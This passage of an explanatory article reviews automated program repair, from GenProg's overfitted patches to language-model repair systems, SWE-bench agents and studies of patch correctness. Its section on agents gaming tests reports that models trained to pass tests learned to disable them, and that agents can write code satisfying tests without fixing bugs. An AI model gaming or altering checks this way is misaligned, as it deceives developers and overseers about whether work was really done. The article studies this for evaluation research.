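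The researchers used homework from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. The six assignments were small, such as finding the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's specification, and the other came mostly from KLEE, a tool that generates tests to exercise every branch of a program. Students submitted 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. GenProg used the instructor's tests to search for patches, and the researchers used the other set to judge them.

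GenProg found a patch for 466 of the 778 programs. The median patch passed 75.0% of the held-out tests, and the mean pass rate was 68.7%. Each program had six to ten held-out tests, so the typical patch failed about two. Patching was unlikely to raise the share of held-out tests that a program passed.

A patch can fit its tests too closely, as happened with one student's median function. The function returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. This time GenProg searched with the six generated tests. One of its patches made the function return the third number if the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and its median was the third number, so the patch passed. But for the numbers 6, 2 and 8, the patched function returns 8 instead of 6. The original function passed six of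 the instructor's seven tests, and the patched one passed only five.

With a different random seed, GenProg produced a sensible repair in which the function returns the third number only after ruling out the other two. Both patches passed the same six tests, so GenProg could not rank one above the other.

Smith and colleagues also found that patches were better when the search used more of the available tests, and much better when it used the instructor's tests rather than the generated ones. This suggests that automatically generating extra tests is not a simple fix for overfitting. Shortening the patches did not help, although GenProg's creators had earlier claimed that it would. Combining several patches for the same bug and taking a majority vote on the output did not help either.

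The students overfitted too. Their final programs often failed held-out tests, and the difference between them and GenProg was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence in GenProg's favor, because the students were beginners who could see how many tests their program had passed but not which ones. The 75% figure also may not hold for large software, because the programs in the study were small. Their size did allow two independent test suites to cover nearly everything they were meant to do, which is rarely possible for a program like php.

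### Replies and further evidence

GenProg's creators, Le Goues and colleagues, concede in the ManyBugs paper that tests are "at best partial and imperfect measures of program correctness". They say that, compared with the 2012 study, their new conditions give more confidence that a passing patch is not degenerate. They also thank Rinard, one of Qi's co-authors, for identifying and correcting problems in the bug set. They neither accept nor dispute the finding that only 2 of the 105 bugs had correct patches.

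Their own results still count a bug as repaired when a patch passes the tests. By that measure, GenProg repaired 90 of the 185 bugs, including 17 of the 24 in libtiff, the same libtiff count as in 2012. Qi and colleagues noted that when they submitted their paper, the new libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code, and the php harness still ran on the patched interpreter. The figure of 90 therefore can't be used as a corrected success rate.

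When ICSE honoured the 2009 paper ten years later, its four authors gave their talk a title that describes the problem well: *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019). In the abstract, they promised to discuss which of their early ideas had lasted, which were "not as prescient", and the role of quality requirements in program repair. The abstract does not mention the dispute over patch counts.

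Some facts count in GenProg's favor. A deletion can be the right repair. For the Python bug that GenProg repaired correctly, the developers' own fix also only deleted an `if` statement. Qi and colleagues also judged that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program does. If so, GenProg could hardly have been expected to guess the new behaviour from a test or two. That count is debatable, since Le Goues and colleagues label only 12 of their 185 bugs as feature additions. But leaving out all 36 would raise the share of bugs with a correct patch only to 3% at most.

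A study of Java programs suggests that the problem was not limited to the faulty harness and this set of bugs. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018) wrote Java versions of GenProg and Kali and ran them on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs with tests. They also ran Nopol, which repairs faulty conditions. The three systems produced 84 patches for 47 of the bugs. The researchers judged 11 patches correct and 61 incorrect, and lacked the expertise to decide on the other 12. Together, the systems correctly repaired 9 of the 224 bugs (4%), and the Java version of GenProg repaired 5 of these.

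That probably understates what GenProg can do in Java. Martinez and colleagues ran it only once on almost every bug, for at most three hours, even though its results depend on chance. More runs would probably have produced more patches, but not necessarily a larger share of correct ones.

A low share of correct patches matters less if developers can quickly tell good suggestions from bad ones. *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) found that correct suggestions speed up debugging for both novices and experienced developers, but that the quality of automatic repairs is still a problem.

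## What repair by language models keeps from GenProg

Recent repair systems mostly use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and code to write more of both. Like GenProg, these systems find a likely location for the bug, change the code there, run the tests and accept a candidate that passes. The main difference is that a language model writes new statements using what it has learned from other programs, whereas GenProg copied statements at random from the program it was repairing.

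A shared outline is weak evidence that repair by language models derives from GenProg, because human programmers debug in much the same way. Some of this work explicitly builds on GenProg, including the systems ChatRepair and EvolRepair described below. Coding agents, which are language models that repeatedly read and edit a codebase and run its tests, have a looser connection to GenProg because they usually don't use a population or crossover.

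### ChatRepair, step by step

*Keep the Conversation Going* (Xia and Zhang, 2023) presented ChatRepair, which repairs Java bugs with an early version of ChatGPT. The paper's subtitle, "Fixing 162 out of 337 bugs for $0.42 each using ChatGPT", echoes the 2012 study's "$8 each", as a footnote confirms.

Xia and Zhang gave ChatRepair the exact location of each bug so that differences in fault localization would not affect the comparison with other systems. In *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on bugs in four programming languages. Repair rates fell sharply when an automatic tool had to find the faulty function. The tool used the same kind of evidence as GenProg's fault localization.

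Models can also misunderstand a bug when they reason about code without running it. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including GPT-5, on 832 Java bugs. The models identified exactly the tests that expose the bug in only 23.0% to 40.9% of cases, whereas GenProg got this information by running the tests. The researchers judged 72.7% of 812 sampled repairs faulty and traced 45.9% of the faults to a wrong idea of where the cause was. The 72.7% includes patches that failed the tests, so it is not a rate of overfitting.

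To propose an edit, ChatRepair removes the faulty line and prompts ChatGPT for a replacement. The prompt contains the rest of the function, the original line, an earlier fix from the same project, and the name, failing line and error message of one failing test. In one bug, a function could not read the hexadecimal number 0Xfade. ChatRepair's patch added checks for the prefixes "0X" and "-0X", the first of which appears in the failing test. GenProg cannot take code from a test or add a check to an existing condition.

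If the patch fails, ChatRepair adds it to the prompt along with the new error message. It starts again from the original prompt after three exchanges to keep the prompt short. GenProg reduces a test run to a score, which can rank candidates but doesn't show why a test failed. ChatRepair correctly fixed 162 of the 337 bugs, while the same model without the test failures and the conversation fixed 105.

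GenProg stops at its first plausible patch. ChatRepair instead uses its remaining tries, up to 100 or 200 in total, to generate alternatives, because the first patch may be wrong. A developer then chooses among the patches.

The $0.42 is not directly comparable with GenProg's $8. Xia and Zhang checked by hand that their 162 patches were correct, whereas the 2012 study counted patches that passed a faulty test harness. But ChatRepair was given the exact location of each bug, and its cost covers only ChatGPT's fees. Xia and Zhang also selected the 337 bugs from 829 because a change to a single function, or in some cases a single line, could fix them. Those bugs and their fixes had been public for years, so some may have been in ChatGPT's training data.

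Coding agents often have to start without a failing test. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, the agent gets the code and a written description of the problem but cannot see the developers' tests for the fix. Several systems therefore generate a test from the description, as Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues explain in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025). One of them, Agentless, writes up to 40 candidate patches and uses its generated test to help choose among them. When the same model writes both the patch and the test, it can make the same mistake in both.

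### EvolRepair brings back the population

Le and Van (2026), in *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair*, return to GenProg's population search. Their system, EvolRepair, keeps the population and the selection by test results, but a language model does the mutation and crossover:

1. Prompt the model for six candidate repairs and test them.
2. Sort the candidates into two groups by which tests they pass.
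3. Form two mixed groups by drawing candidates from both.
4. Show the model all the candidates in a group and prompt it to write one better program. Do this for each of the four groups.
5. Pick three single candidates, favoring those that pass more tests, and prompt the model to fix each one using a report of its failures.
6. Keep the best distinct programs and repeat, for at most five rounds.

The grouping uses which tests each candidate passes, information that GenProg's score discards. Suppose one candidate fails only tests 1 and 2 out of ten, and another fails only tests 3 and 4. Both pass eight tests, so they are equal by a plain count, but a program that combines them might pass all ten. EvolRepair measures their similarity as the number of tests both pass divided by the number at least one passes, here 6/10. The mixed groups bring dissimilar candidates together.

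Language models had already been used for mutation. Grishina, Liventsev and colleagues (2025) describe SEIDR, which writes programs from a description and then debugs them, in *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models*. They note that SEIDR can equally be seen as genetic programming in which models create and mutate the programs.

Le and Van tested EvolRepair on 326 faulty programs that Claude models had written for 120 programming problems. They compared it with a single prompt, with ChatRepair, and with REx, which balances promising candidates against less explored ones when choosing what to refine next. The table shows the share of programs repaired in one run.

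| Method | Llama 3.3 | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 30.98% | 73.01% | 82.52% |
| ChatRepair | 34.36% | 85.92% | 93.25% |
| REx | 38.34% | 90.26% | 94.48% |
| EvolRepair | 43.25% | 92.94% | 96.63% |
| EvolRepair's cost per program | $0.033 | $0.023 | $0.011 |

The comparison separates the effect of the search method from that of the model fairly well. Each method used the same three models, and ChatRepair and REx could make 41 attempts, as many as EvolRepair makes in five full rounds. Most of the success still comes from the model, since DeepSeek V3.1 repaired more than four-fifths of the programs with one prompt. With that model, EvolRepair repaired about seven more of the 326 programs than REx did.

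Le and Van also tested EvolRepair with parts removed, using DeepSeek V3.1 as the model. Without crossover, the success rate fell from 96.63% to 94.50%, about the same as REx. Without mutation, it fell to 88.11%. Either change may also have left the search with fewer attempts. Grouping candidates at random gave 93.67%, which is worse than having no crossover. Grouping them by score gave 96.03%, about two programs fewer than the full system, and that difference is the evidence that it matters which tests a candidate passes, and not only how many.

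The experiment doesn't include a comparison with random search, the test most damaging to GenProg. Here, random search would mean prompting the model 41 times independently and keeping any program that passes. Le and Van show that crossover often produces a program that passes tests that only one or another of its parents had passed. But the prompt includes the full problem statement, so the model may sometimes be solving the problem from scratch instead of combining its parents' code.

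EvolRepair also counts a repair as correct if it passes the tests that guided the search, and it uses no held-out tests. The repairs in the table are therefore what work on GenProg calls plausible patches.

### Patches that pass and are wrong

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, audited 33 studies, from GenProg's time to current coding agents. For each study, they recorded where the tests came from, whether the repair system had seen them, what behaviour the tests covered, what defined the expected output, how reliably the tests ran, and who judged the patches. They did not calculate an overall error rate because the studies examined different sets of patches in different ways.

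The table gives results from three of these studies. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined three repair systems, and *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined the top 30 agents. Both used SWE-bench Verified, 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for quality.

| Study | Patches examined | Further check | Patches that failed it |
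|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 that passed a generated test | Developers' tests | 50 (21.8%) |
| Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4o | 176 that passed a generated test | Developers' tests | 58 (33.0%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 that passed the benchmark | All of the developers' tests | 68 (7.8%) |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 that passed the benchmark | Strengthened tests | 2,184 (19.8%) |

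Ahmed and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues' work on held-out tests as an inspiration. One of their examples is a bug in how the web framework Django displays stored data. The bug report described a single case, and the generated test checked only that case. The model revised its patch until it passed the generated test, but the patch failed the developers' test, which also covered data that is not valid JSON, a common text format.

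Such revision made overfitting more common. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it produced 22 more patches that passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the developers' tests. Overfitting persisted even when the model was told only whether its patch had passed the generated test. Of the 14 patches obtained this way, 8 failed the developers' tests.

Wang and colleagues describe a patch by the repair system CodeStory that closely resembles GenProg's deletions, such as its removal of libtiff's overflow check. In one mode, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. CodeStory's patch skipped the check in that mode, so SymPy then accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

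Wang and colleagues also generated new tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix. They found that 260 of the 877 patches behaved differently from the fix, though this does not always mean a patch is wrong. They inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51.

Yu and colleagues ran the most recent and largest of the three studies. They wrote tests for code that the existing tests did not reach, and deliberately created wrong patches to find out what the tests missed. With the stronger tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Stronger tests can also be unfair. According to Wu and colleagues, the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks at first required behaviour specific to the developers' own patch, and the researchers had to revise or remove them.

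These agents still do far better than GenProg, which got 105 of its 110 plausible patches wrong. The bugs and checks differ, and a patch that passes stronger tests may still be wrong, but these factors probably do not explain such a large gap.

Harness errors also persist, and can cause a good patch to be recorded as a failure. In *Decided or Open?*, Nafis (2026) examined patches that exactly matched the developer's fix and so should have passed. On bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA, a model trained for repair, had produced such patches, the archived results recorded failures for 33.5% of GPT-4's patches but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Anyone who relied on these results to compare the models would blame GPT-4 for faults in the harness.

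### Can software detect the wrong patches?

Overfitting detectors try to predict whether a plausible patch is correct. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.35% accuracy for a detector tested on 2,274 patches pooled from more than 30 repair tools. The mix of correct and incorrect patches in such a pool may be very different from what a developer would see.

Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, tested other detectors on more realistic sets of patches. One set contained 819 patches that ten older repair tools had produced under the same conditions, of which 129 were correct. For the 45 bugs with at least one correct patch, the researchers estimated how many patches a developer would have to read to find one. For 71% to 96% of the bugs, depending on the detector, reading patches at random until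 the chance of success reached 95% took no more effort than using the detector.

That result slightly understates the detectors' performance. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so no detector could do better than random choice. On average, two of the five detectors required reading slightly fewer patches than random choice did, about 8.5 instead of 9. But on RepairLLaMA's patches, none of the five was significantly better than chance on a measure that accounts for both correct and overfitting patches.

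### When an agent games its tests

GenProg deleted code without any information about what the code or the tests were for. A coding agent can read the tests, work out what they check, and write code that satisfies them without fixing the bug. It may also be able to change the tests. Ahmed and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which training models with rewards for passing tests led them to disable tests instead of improving the code.

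An agent might skip a check because it misunderstood the bug or because it worked out that no test covers the check, and the finished patch may not reveal which. Telling these apart requires a record of what the agent read and did. Changing a test is not always cheating, because a generated test can be wrong. The revision process that Ahmed and colleagues studied let the model change the code, the generated test or both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed only the code in 18 of its 22 successful revisions, only the test in 3 and both in 1.

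### Asking for more than passing tests

A stricter evaluation requires a patch to pass tests that had no influence on it. Wu and colleagues count a test as independent only if the repair system had access to neither the test nor its result before it chose a patch. The final check should also cover the program's other behaviour. When Ahmed and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the developers' tests for each bug, 13 of the 223 patches that passed those tests broke something else.

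Some checks can be run without anyone specifying the correct output. The tool Opad looks for crashes and memory errors, the kind of harm some of GenProg's patches caused. Wu and colleagues report that it rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches. But adding it to the repair system SPR led to only one more correct repair, because the system still has to generate a correct patch after a wrong one is rejected.

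A mathematical proof can cover every input within its stated limits, while tests cover only a sample. Such proofs can take a lot of work. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years.

A proof also covers only the properties someone has specified. A proof of memory safety, for example, rules out memory errors but does not show that the program computes the right results. The sorting program that GenProg "repaired" by making it always return an empty list could be proved memory-safe, and even proved to return its output in order. To rule it out, someone would have to specify that the output contain the same items as the input. A proof may also hold only under certain conditions, such as inputs up to a set size.
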